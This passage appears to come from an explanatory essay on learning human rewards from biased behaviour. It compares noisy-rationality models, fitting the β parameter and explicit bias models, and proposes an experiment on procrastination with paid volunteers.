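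When the learner instead assumed noisy rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its starting beliefs. In the table for Alice, for example, the first learner gave less than a 5% chance after eight days to the truth, that she cared about the paper, whereas a learner that had never observed her would still have given it 50%. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results when the learner's model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even an incorrect model of short-sightedness was better than leaving it out.

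A simpler remedy is to keep noisy rationality and fit β to each person. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked people to pursue a reward the researchers already knew, estimated β from the results, and used that value to infer unknown rewards. In simulations, this helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists and pessimists, whose mistakes depend so much on what is at stake that no single β describes them. Even where fitting β helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

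Guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. If a person makes a choice that gives her 2 units less reward than her best option, noisy rationality assigns that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β) under her true reward. This upper limit is 14% if β is 1 and less than 0.005% if β is 5, so a learner that overestimates β may discard the true reward because of one mistake. If she never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner uses.

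Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless doesn't contradict this, because it assumes unlimited observations of a noisily rational person. With that much data, a wrong β only scales the inferred rewards up or down, provided the learner considers rewards of every size. With five demonstrations, β determines how far one slip can mislead the learner. More data can therefore correct the error from a wrong β, but not the error from omitting a bias such as Alice's impatience.

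Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the results from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already got nearly right. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose the kind of feedback. Such a learner can switch to route comparisons when someone has trouble with the controls.

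### A measurement with real people

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers know. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers who asked real people for their true rewards would need a theory of how biases affect the answers, and would not find out if that theory were wrong.

Researchers could avoid this by running a version of Alice's nine days and setting the payments themselves. Each volunteer would get a tedious job, such as transcribing recordings, with a deadline nine days away and a payment two days after finishing. The researchers would vary the payment at random between groups. The learner would be given only the times when people worked, and would have to infer how much each group had been offered. It matters that the job is actually tedious, because people seldom procrastinate when only points on a screen are at stake.

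The researchers would fit several models of the human to data from one set of volunteers, ranging from noisy rationality to hyperbolic discounting and a flexible network. On a second set, they would measure how far each model diverged from what people did and how far its inferred payments were from the real ones, using 30, 300 and 3,000 records. The error in the inferred payments that remained at 3,000 records would be mostly model error. If that error fell steadily as the divergence fell, as Hong and colleagues found in Lunar Lander, improving the models would be worth the effort even though none would be perfect. If two models predicted behaviour about equally well but inferred very different payments, Skalse and Abate's warning would apply to ordinary people as well as to worst cases.

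The researchers should also use the inferred payments to predict what a third set of volunteers would do under a new deadline or when offered a shortcut. A model that had mistaken procrastination for indifference might pass every test on the original nine days but get these predictions wrong. Finishing a paid job is still a simpler goal than most things people care about, and someone who puts off a transcription may not put off a visit to her mother in the same way.
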